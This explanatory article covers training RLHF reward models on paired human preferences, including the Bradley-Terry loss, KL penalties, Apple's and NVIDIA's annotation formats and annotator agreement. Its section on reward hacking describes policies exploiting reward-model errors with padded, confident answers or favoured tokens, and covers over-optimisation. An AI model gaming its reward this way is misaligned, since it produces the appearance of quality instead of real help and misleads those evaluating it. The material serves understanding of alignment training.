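# Training a reward model on paired responses graded for instruction-following, verbosity, truthfulness and harmlessness

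## What a reward model learns from paired responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to reflect how good people would judge the response to be. Developers build reward models because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. They use the numbers to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers it has produced. Engineers call this language model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule that selects a system's next action.

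The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to answer questions, because a raw model has only learned to continue text and may follow one question with several more. Then they collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, generates answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In an early version from 2017, people chose between clips of Atari games. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made the three steps the standard method for training chatbots. It used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the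 second and 31,000 for the third.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Readers can say which of two responses they prefer even when there is no correct answer to check them against. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and prints both results for comparison. Lambert also argues for preference data on the grounds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

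Annotators can compare two responses more easily than they can score them. An annotator who never scores above 7 out of 10 and one who never scores below 7 will give scores that don't match, but they may still agree on every comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that comparisons are simple and fit standard probabilistic models of choice. Developers sometimes collect ratings too, but they commonly train on the rankings and keep the ratings as extra information.

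A preference label is only relative. The annotator chooses the better of two responses, and both may be wrong. Preferences are also less objective than the labels in a mathematics dataset, because annotators work under instructions and time pressure and bring their own cultural context, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, a network needs a rule that links two scores to the probability of a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes a loss based on it as the standard recipe. The model gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. An item twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three. If each strength is written as e raised to a score, the rule becomes:

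P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(score gap), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score gap is the preference score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1, and the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the annotator's choice.

For each pair of responses, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's recorded choice. The loss is therefore large when the model is confidently wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

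| Score gap | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is one minus the probability, which determines how strongly each pair changes the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining and describes the effect as strongest for near-ties. Under the formula, however, the effect is even stronger when the network scores the worse response higher.

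The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. The original layer predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers replace it with a small one that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They commonly train on the data for only one pass, since a second risks overfitting.

### Scores from different prompts do not compare

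Only the gap enters the formula, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Take any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt x and not on the response, and add it to both scores:

[score(x, chosen) + c(x)] − [score(x, rejected) + c(x)] = score(x, chosen) − score(x, rejected)

Adding the same constant to the scores of both responses to a prompt leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged. Suppose two responses to a request for a haiku score 2 and 1, while two responses to a tax question score 7 and 6. Subtracting 5 from both tax scores gives 2 and 1, which fits the annotators' choices equally well. The scores therefore don't show that the worse tax answer, at 6, is better than the better haiku, at 2, or that a response scoring 7 is good. A trained network does set an overall level for each prompt's scores, but the comparisons did not determine that level. *From Approximation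 to Emergence* accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effect, and not reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

The missing zero point matters only for some uses of the scores. It is harmless in best-of-N selection, the simplest use, where developers sample N responses to one prompt, score them all and return the highest-scoring one. A shift that depends only on the prompt changes all N scores by the same amount, so the same response still ranks highest. Best-of-N selection also leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

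In a related method, rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, and shifting all of one prompt's scores by the same amount can do damage. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Taking the best response to each prompt is safe. Taking the five best overall gives the third prompt two places and the fifth prompt none, because its best response scores only 0.6. Adding 0.5 to all four of the fifth prompt's scores would give it at least three of the five places, even though every within-prompt comparison would stay the same.

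### Training the policy without letting it drift

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. Its aim is a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with:

maximise the average of: score(x, y) − β × drift

Here y is a response that the policy generates to prompt x. The drift is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A simple estimate is the log-probability of the response under the policy minus its log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. If these are −40 and −45, the estimate is 5. With β set to 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, so a response that scored 3.0 counts as 2.5. A response that the starting model was very unlikely to write therefore needs a much higher score to be worth producing.

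The penalty is used because the reward model's scores are only partly reliable, and least reliable on text unlike anything the annotators compared. Lambert reports that when optimisation goes wrong, policies repeat themselves, switch languages, or write easy-to-follow mathematics that ends in badly wrong answers. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase the score.

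A shift in score that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the ideal policy under this objective either. That policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The shift multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. Some algorithms also remove the shift at every update. One is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which Apple (2025) names as its main method in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. It samples several responses to a prompt and credits each with its score minus the average score of the others.

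### What a bare choice leaves out

An annotator might compare two answers to a medical question, one of 300 words with headings and one of 80 words with a mistake in it, and pick the longer one. The record then shows only that the first answer beat the second, not whether it was more accurate, safer, closer to what the user asked for, or just longer.

A network can lower its loss by using any feature that correlates with winning. Suppose every pair contains one long and one short response, and the long one wins 70% of the time. A network that outputs 0.85 for every long response and 0 for every short one, using no information about accuracy, lowers the average loss from 0.69, the value for giving each response an even chance of winning, to 0.61. More pairs of the same kind will not reveal this reliance on length as long as length and quality remain correlated.

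Annotators also make systematic errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that they may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert adds flattery, verbosity, formatting habits and the outsized influence of a response's opening words, and considers verbosity and formatting easier to detect and mitigate than flattery. Apple supplements the choice between two responses with separate grades for each, which it calls single-sided grading.

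### Reward hacking

A policy trained against a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, such as mistaken associations, instead of giving better responses. This is called reward hacking. It requires no intention, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. The policy may produce long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, or repeat rare tokens that the reward model happens to score highly.

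The typical sign of over-optimisation is a reward score that keeps rising while quality, as measured by people or independent tests, peaks and then falls. In an experiment published in 2022 and described by Lambert, researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained the policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This method detects errors specific to one half of the data, but if both halves favoured longer responses, added length would have looked like real improvement. Lambert considers some over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward is a learned approximation. A stronger drift penalty reduces it, though training may then take more steps.

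### Where human pairs are still in use

Developers have good reason not to use a reward model where a program can check the answer. The program compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and returns the same score every time with very little computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a policy can find flaws in a learned reward more easily. It acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

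Apple's training of its 2025 models closely follows this division. A reward model fitted to preference data scores responses to general text prompts in many languages and to prompts that combine text with images. Fixed rules check the answers to mathematics problems and to science questions with pictures. In human evaluations of multilingual performance, the models after RLHF won 16 comparisons for every 9 they lost against the models before it. The RLHF stage also included the rule-checked problems, so the gain cannot be attributed to the reward model alone.

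For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA again used human choices, this time to train a generative reward model, a large language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it scores and ranks them. The training data came from HelpSteer3, a set of human-annotated preferences; Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots; and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused this data. By October 2026, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA had a specialist "alignment teacher" that learned chat mainly through RLHF, using data that included newly collected preferences, while separate teachers learned reasoning and tool use. Super, the larger of the two final models, then learned from all the teachers, with the alignment teacher handling 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second.

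Researchers disagree about whether a generative judge is better than a network that outputs only a number. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative models generalise better and so lower the risk of reward hacking. Lambert writes that generative models tend to score below existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Size may explain part of the disagreement. NVIDIA's judge has 235 billion parameters, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that single-number models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion but improved little at 70 billion, whereas generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

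Written rubrics are the other alternative to paired responses. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, for instance that a museum curator's answer must name exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, and a language model checks the response against the list. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) observes that this makes the standard explicit and easier to audit, but policies can exploit an incomplete rubric too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics also depend strongly on the quality of the model that does the checking. Rubrics do not necessarily replace paired responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge on pairs, with a reward for reaching the recorded preference.

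The exact mix of human and machine preferences used to train the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all its human preference data and the methods they used to collect it. He estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and machine labels as consistent but prone to systematic error. He reports that companies across the industry still regard human data as a substantial advantage over competitors.

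## Designing the preference record

Apple's preference records include grades that preserve some of the reasons behind an annotator's choice. In the company's 2024 report on the language models behind Apple Intelligence, each record contains the prompt, the chosen response, the rejected response, one preference level and four grades for each response. The preference level is negligibly better, slightly better, better or significantly better. For instruction-following, truthfulness and harmlessness, annotators mark a major issue, a minor issue or no issue. For verbosity, they choose between too verbose, too short and just right.

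That list comes from an appendix, and the main text uses other names. One passage has "conciseness" in place of verbosity, and another gives the four aspects as instruction following, safety, factuality and presentation. Presentation would normally include headings and lists as well as length, so annotators may have judged more than the label "verbosity" suggests, and the grade may not separate length from formatting.

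### A worked record

Suppose the prompt is "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue." An annotator compares two answers and marks the chosen one "better", the second-highest preference level. The rest of the record might look like this:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Sunlight contains all the colours of the rainbow, and the gas molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths far more strongly than long red ones. The scattered blue light reaches our eyes from every part of the sky, so the whole sky looks blue." (45 words) | An accurate explanation under the headings "Sunlight", "Scattering" and "Why not violet?" (180 words) |
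| Instruction-following | No issue | Major issue |
| Verbosity | Just right | Too verbose |
| Truthfulness | No issue | No issue |
| Harmlessness | No issue | No issue |

The rejected response ignored the two-sentence limit, and the annotator marked it down for both instruction-following and verbosity. The two bad grades are not independent evidence because they reflect the same fault. Both responses were graded as having no truthfulness issue, so accuracy probably did not decide the choice.

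Without the grades, a network could fit this choice just as well by favouring short answers or penalising headings.

### Grading each response or comparing the pair

Apple asks about each response separately. The alternative is to ask which response is better on each attribute. The annotators of MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs, compared responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then gave an overall preference.

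Comparisons pick up smaller differences than separate grades do. If both responses contain a minor error, they get the same truthfulness grade under Apple's scheme, but an annotator comparing them could still pick the more accurate one. Separate grades can show that both responses are seriously wrong, which a comparison cannot. They also keep roughly the same meaning from one prompt to the next, unlike scores from a model trained only on comparisons. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes an NVIDIA dataset with ratings from 0 to 4, gives this consistency as one reason for training on ratings.

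The two methods also require different amounts of annotation. For the original HelpSteer dataset, annotators rated four responses to each prompt one by one. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer* that this work grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of that number. Four responses need four ratings or six comparisons, and nine need nine ratings or 36 comparisons. With only two responses, rating takes more work than comparing. Apple's four attributes require eight grades but would require only four comparisons.

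Even when annotators grade each response separately, the other response can affect the grade. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA cut the number of responses to two and had each annotator rate them one after the other, because early analysis suggested that this produced better-calibrated ratings. The other response can also influence a grade in unwanted ways. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark whether messages that AI agents had written on a user's behalf leaked private information, and whether they omitted something the task needed. Annotators saw both messages but not the agent's full working material, so they judged omissions largely by what the other message contained. They might not have marked the same message as incomplete if the other one had contained less. Apple's "too short" grade is open to the same effect. Truthfulness grades are less so, because annotators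 can check claims against an outside source.

The order of the questions also matters. Apple uses the separate questions to guide the choice between the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) publishes guidelines for a later NVIDIA dataset that go further and link the two numerically. Annotators first rate each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. They may then call one response "much better" only if the ratings differ by at least two points, and "slightly better" only if they differ by at most one. Such rules catch careless work, but they also make the preference partly a restatement of the ratings. If the ratings later predict the preferences well, that is partly because the form required them to agree.

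Two attributes can also overlap so much that one adds little to the other. In HelpSteer2, the ratings for correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. Wang and colleagues explain that nearly all the responses were coherent, so their helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. The correlation could also have arisen because annotators gave high marks for correctness to answers they already liked.

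Apple's truthfulness scale is also ambiguous, because "no issue" can mean either that the annotator checked the claims or that they merely noticed nothing wrong. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, annotators state how confident they are about correctness and choose "unsure" when they cannot verify key information. Apple's published format has no equivalent. A confidence field would be easy to add and especially useful for long answers, which contain more claims to check.

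### Judging length and describing it

Apple's verbosity grade records a judgement of whether the response is too long, too short or the right length. HelpSteer's 0-to-4 verbosity scale is closer to a description of how much detail the response contains. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a 4 can reflect either rich, insightful detail or repetition, so it does not in itself mean the response is too long. The guidelines also allow a wrong answer to count as succinct.

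Apple's grades can change with the prompt even when the answers stay the same, whereas a pure description would not. If the user had asked for a detailed explanation of why the sky is blue, an annotator might well change both grades, marking the 45-word answer too short and the 180-word answer just right.

HelpSteer2's scale falls in between, because annotators rate length against what the prompt leads a user to expect. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt is a question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets a 0 for verbosity, and an eight-word sentence with the same meaning gets a 2, for average length. An eight-word response would almost certainly score lower if the prompt were a request for an essay.

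Annotators can either judge whether a response's length suits the prompt or describe how long the response is. The judgement is closer to what a reward model needs to learn, because the length users want depends on the prompt. Descriptions are useful for finding out whether annotators favour long answers in general, but a program can count the words instead. If the budget allows only one question about length, the judgement is the better choice.

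The judging scale has a complication of its own. Major issue, minor issue and no issue run from bad to good. The verbosity grades have an order by length (too short, just right, too verbose), but the best value is in the middle. Suppose a developer codes them as v = 0, 1 and 2 and adds w × v to the reward:

- "just right" beats "too short" only if w is positive;
- "just right" beats "too verbose" only if w is negative.

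No single weight satisfies both conditions. Averaging the verbosity ratings also fails, because if one annotator rates a response too short and another rates it too verbose, the mean is 1, or "just right", which neither chose.

There is also no natural way to rank excess length against missing detail. A one-line reply to a request for a report may be useless, while an overlong reply to a simple question may only waste a minute. But an overlong reply can do more harm than a short one if it makes a safety warning easy to miss. It is safer to store three unordered categories, or to ask two yes-or-no questions, one about excess and one about missing detail.

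Descriptive scales have the same problem once someone converts them into a reward. Wang and colleagues searched for the best weights to combine the five HelpSteer2 attributes into one score for a benchmark, and the weight for verbosity in their 70-billion-parameter model was −0.4. When the other four ratings are equal, the least verbose response always scores highest. An answer is penalised for being too short only if the missing detail lowers another rating, such as correctness.

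### Ties and pairs with no good answer

Apple's format has no tie option, so an annotator who sees no difference must still choose a response and can mark it "negligibly better". The case for forcing a choice is that every comparison yields a usable record and that people sometimes have a weak preference they would not otherwise report. If indifferent annotators chose at random, their choices would roughly cancel out over many pairs. But people who can't separate two answers on quality may choose by whatever is easiest to see, such as length, layout or position on the screen, and those choices do not cancel out.

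The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines tell annotators that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, because they already penalise irrelevant padding as poor clarity and missing information as incompleteness. When two responses seem tied, however, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one. This makes labels more consistent, but it also adds a preference for brevity to the records where quality does not differ. An analyst who had not read the guidelines could mistake that preference for one that users share.

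The scale for HelpSteer3-Preference runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and has no zero. Ties still occur because Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA average the three scores that agree most and round to the nearest whole number. For example, scores of −1, +1 and +1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0. They treat the pair as a tie and exclude it from reward-model training, even though two of the three annotators preferred the second response.

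MultiPref's annotators could declare a tie. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that ties make up 26% of the annotations after pairs with very long texts are removed, and it ignores them in both training and testing. A developer could instead train on ties with a target probability of 0.5, because a tie between two carefully read answers is evidence that their scores should be close.

A pair of equally good answers is also different from a pair of equally bad ones. HelpSteer3-Preference has an option, "neither response is valid", for pairs so poor that picking a winner is pointless. If any annotator selects it, NVIDIA removes the pair. Apple's format has no such option, but its grades can largely serve the same purpose. For example, a developer can find pairs in which both responses have a major truthfulness issue and decide whether to train on them.

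### What a bare pair throws away

An Apple record can carry one of four preference levels and, for each response, one of 81 combinations of grades, which makes 4 × 81 × 81 = 26,244 possible sets of labels. Many training programs accept only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so converting a record to their format discards all these distinctions.

A majority vote also hides disagreement between annotators, because it gives a three-to-one split the same label as a unanimous choice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators favoured different responses in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead keeps the share of annotators who preferred each response, so a three-to-one split becomes 0.75. Most developers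 cannot do this, because they collect only one judgement per pair. To imitate typical training data, *ResponseRank* had to use only one of MultiPref's four annotations for each pair, chosen at random.

Annotators' written reasons are also often lost. PrivacyAlign's annotators had to explain each preference. Tamber and colleagues showed a language model the human labels and reasons for two earlier responses to a prompt, then had it judge new responses to the same prompt. Agents trained with these judgments were sometimes better than agents trained with a generative reward model that had learned from the annotations in advance. Explanations take time to write, so a developer might ask for them on only part of the data.

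Keeping all the fields adds almost no overhead, and a developer can produce the three-part version from the full record at any time. A developer who keeps only the three-part version cannot recover the other fields.

### How other formats compare

OpenAI's labelling form for InstructGPT came before all of these datasets and already combined separate questions about each response with a ranking of the responses. UltraFeedback, released in 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human annotators. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, records which response in each pair is more helpful and which is safer.

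| Format | Comparison | Labels for each response | Ties and invalid pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | One winner, four levels | Three-value grades for instruction-following, verbosity, truthfulness and harmlessness | Neither option |
| InstructGPT form | Ranking of four to nine responses | Overall quality from 1 to 7; yes-or-no questions on failed instructions, invented facts and several kinds of harmful content | Ties encouraged for similar quality |
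| HelpSteer2 | None; developers derive it from the ratings | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4; the guidelines add safety as pass or fail | Equal ratings possible |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | One winner, three levels, with a short reason | The guidelines ask for ratings from 1 to 5 on the same five attributes, plus checkboxes for specific faults | No tie; "neither response is valid" |
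| UltraFeedback | None; developers derive it from the ratings | GPT-4 ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness | Equal ratings possible |
| MultiPref | Overall, helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, each clear or slight | None | Ties allowed |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Two winners: more helpful and safer | Safe or unsafe, with type and severity of harm | No tie |

Apple's format is unusual because it combines a graded choice with a judgement of whether each response's length suits the prompt. InstructGPT, UltraFeedback, MultiPref and PKU-SafeRLHF have no separate question about length.

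The formats differ most in how they treat harm. OpenAI at first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because the answer depended too much on guesses about how someone would use the text. It then asked more specific questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or gave harmful advice. Apple's single harmlessness grade is quicker to fill in but leaves more to the annotator's interpretation. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference skip unsafe requests, so its pairs contain little guidance on when a model should refuse.

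When a helpful answer is also dangerous, a single overall choice depends on which quality the guidelines put first. PKU-SafeRLHF records separate winners for helpfulness and harmlessness, which leaves that decision until training. Apple's format requires the decision during labelling, although the harmlessness grades at least allow a developer to find these pairs.

A reward model trained on AI grades inherits the grader's mistakes, and four grades from the same model are not independent. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 picked the better response only 86% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models, and that it tends to favour its own answers.

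### Metadata worth keeping

Apple's published list of fields covers the texts and labels but not the circumstances in which annotators produced them. Five more fields are worth storing with every record because most are hard or impossible to reconstruct later.

A preference record identifies the annotator by pseudonym and names the company that supplied them or, for AI grading, the exact model version. Identifying annotators let Tamber and colleagues remove all the work of those whose explanations were consistently poor. The supplier matters because annotators from different companies may use the preference levels differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI mostly chose "better", while those from Translated, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger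 verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers therefore closer in quality.

Display order is easy to lose, because the labels "chosen" and "rejected" replace "first" and "second". Developers should randomise the order and store it. HelpSteer3-Preference retains the positions, so its preferences can be checked for a lean towards either one. The average preference is −0.003 overall, which is almost neutral, but −0.128 for coding prompts, a slight lean towards the first response. Annotators could be favouring whichever response comes first, or better models could be appearing first more often.

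An analyst can tell those two explanations apart only if the record includes the source model of each response. This field is especially important for Apple, which collects responses from a "model committee" made up of its latest promising models, trained by several methods, and the best models from earlier rounds. If one member writes answers that are both longer and better, length will correlate with quality throughout the batch. With the source recorded, an analyst can check whether the longer answer still tends to win in comparisons between the same two models.

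Recording a token count for each response, with the name of the tokeniser, lets researchers study length without reprocessing the texts. The count should cover the text the annotator saw, and a flag should mark responses that hit the generation limit. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a list of eczema treatments that breaks off mid-word, and an annotator might blame such a response for its length when the fault is the missing ending. Researchers can also use the counts to see what later filtering removes. *ResponseRank* dropped every pair with a text of more than 1,024 tokens, which cut MultiPref from 10,461 pairs to 9,846 and removed some of the pairs most informative about very long answers.

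Each record needs the version of the guidelines in force when it was labelled. HelpSteer2 rates correctness from 0 to 4, and the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines rate it from 1 to 5, so a 4 is the highest score in the first and the second-highest in the other. The checkbox for irrelevant information also moved from correctness to coherence, so a padded but accurate answer might lose points for correctness under the older guidelines and for coherence under the newer ones. OpenAI changed its InstructGPT instructions more fundamentally, asking labellers to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions faithfully could choose different winners from the same pair.

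## Collecting the labels and measuring agreement

Before anyone labels a pair, developers must decide which prompts to use, which models will write the responses and how many people will judge them. Afterwards, they must decide how to handle disagreements among the judges. NVIDIA has published far more detail about these steps than Apple.

### Choosing prompts and responses

More than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 come from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. Wang and colleagues grouped the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them. They also had a language model rate each prompt's complexity on five levels, and gave the most complex level twice the weight of the others. They removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because their annotators had no programming expertise and were only required to know English. For HelpSteer3-Preference,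 Wang and colleagues filled these gaps by recruiting people with software engineering experience, science degrees or fluency in one of 13 other languages.

The two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt always came from different sources. Three generations of NVIDIA's models wrote 86% of the responses, the open model Mixtral wrote 8%, and human writers wrote 6%. For some responses, NVIDIA also varied the style by giving its models randomly chosen attribute levels to aim for. This helps reduce confounding, because the random variation does not depend on how good the model is.

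Apple renews its model committee, the group of models that generate the responses, for every batch of labels. The new members are models trained with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Annotators compare the committee's responses, Apple updates the reward model with their choices, and the next round of training produces candidates for the next committee.

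Each round of training changes what the policy writes, so a fixed dataset covers the policy's responses less and less well. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and NVIDIA was still reusing the pairs in 2026. Responses from several strong models are also probably closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

### Instructing the annotators

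NVIDIA hired about 1,000 US annotators for HelpSteer2 through the labelling company Scale AI. At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on the 0-to-4 scale, two more people rated it. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, so a pair of responses rated on five attributes received about 34 ratings.

Agreement was low at first, partly because the guidelines did not cover some cases. Wang and colleagues had to decide, for example, whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the request is unclear. The vendor had at least two people review each annotation, and it removed the work of annotators whom it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with the others. Removing people for consistent disagreement can exclude careful annotators with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

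General guidelines cannot cover what matters most for each prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a language model that writes a separate guideline for each pair and labels the pair's task category, objectivity and controversiality. Human checkers who reviewed 500 of these items agreed with more than 90% of the category and controversiality labels and rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. A mistaken guideline could push everyone who judges the pair in the same direction, which would raise agreement but lower accuracy.

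### What the agreement figures mean

NVIDIA measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between two annotators with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The quadratic-weighted version squares the difference between two ratings, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. If the average squared difference is 0.8 and chance would give 3.2, kappa is 1 − 0.8/3.2 = 0.75.

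Wang and colleagues report kappa for HelpSteer2 at three stages:

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After final filter | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.326 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.321 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.259 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.134 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.206 |

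The increase probably comes partly from clearer guidelines and partly from selection. Each sample had up to five annotations, and NVIDIA kept only the three that agreed most. It then removed about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, NVIDIA and its vendor discarded about half of all annotations. Keeping the closest ratings raises kappa even if nobody's judgement improves, so a new annotator would probably agree with the existing ones less than the kappa of 0.791 suggests.

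The final filter was based only on helpfulness. This may explain why it raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, which is closely correlated with helpfulness, but by only 0.012 for verbosity.

Verbosity's kappa may be low because the responses differ little in verbosity, rather than because annotators disagree more about it. The published verbosity ratings have a standard deviation of 0.76, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. If individual ratings are spread about as widely, chance would produce an average squared difference of roughly 1.15 for verbosity and 3.23 for helpfulness. The final kappas then imply actual squared differences of 0.52 and 0.67. By this estimate, annotators' verbosity ratings are slightly closer together than their helpfulness ratings. But because the responses also differ less in verbosity, disagreement obscures more of the difference that a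 reward model is supposed to learn.

### Turning several choices into one

NVIDIA also asked its HelpSteer2 annotators which response they preferred and how strongly, on the −3 to +3 scale it later reused for HelpSteer3-Preference, where negative scores favour the first response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe how they excluded pairs with too much disagreement before averaging the rest. Take a pair with the scores [−3, −1, 2, 3]:

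1. Find the three scores that lie closest together. The scores −3, −1 and 2 span five points, while −1, 2 and 3 span four, so the −3 drops out.
2. Check the span of the remaining three. It is more than two points, so the whole pair is excluded.

Without the second step, the average of −1, 2 and 3 would have been 1.33, which rounds to 1. The pair would have entered the training data as a slight preference for the second response, although one annotator considered the first much better.

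The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489. Filtering alone raised this figure, as no annotator revised a choice. Keeping the three closest scores for each pair and removing pairs whose scores still spanned more than two points, about 10% of the total, raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average score rounded to zero, another 22%, raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

The extra question was still useful, because 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings showed a consistent preference for one response. With ratings alone, these pairs would have counted as ties.

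Annotators also slightly favoured the second response, preferring it in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of the difference came from "slightly better" choices (18.5% against 14.8%). As with the coding prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether this was because of the position itself or the models that appeared there. Helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response, but they do not identify the cause, because annotators rated the responses in sequence too. A developer could separate the two causes by showing each pair in one order to half of its annotators and in the reverse order to the rest. A preference due to better models would stay with the same response when the order was reversed. The difference is small compared with the position biases of 25% to 75% that Wang and colleagues cite for some language models used as judges.

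### Mistakes and differences of taste

Filtering out disagreement makes sense if it mostly comes from mistakes. In its 2025 report, Apple found that graders' preferences differ on about 20–30% of its preference data. The prompts that divide graders are usually subjective, difficult or obscure, and graders also tend to disagree about which response is better when they struggle to judge how helpful each one is. Expertise can resolve only some of these disagreements. For example, a specialist could settle a difficult question about tax law, but not which of two good poems everyone should prefer.

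*Diverging Preferences* looks at the causes directly, using pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators chose different winners. More than one cause can apply to a pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

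In one MultiPref example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator could reasonably prefer either. Overall, the researchers found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of disagreements. This figure is approximate because they sorted the causes by hand and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

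Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Filtering out contested pairs therefore removes many of the pairs in which people want different lengths, and a reward model trained on the rest gets little evidence of those differences. Filtering also makes people appear to agree more than they do. Kappa for HelpSteer2 falls to 0.389 when the discarded annotations are restored, and it is 0.268 for MultiPref, whose annotations were not filtered this way.

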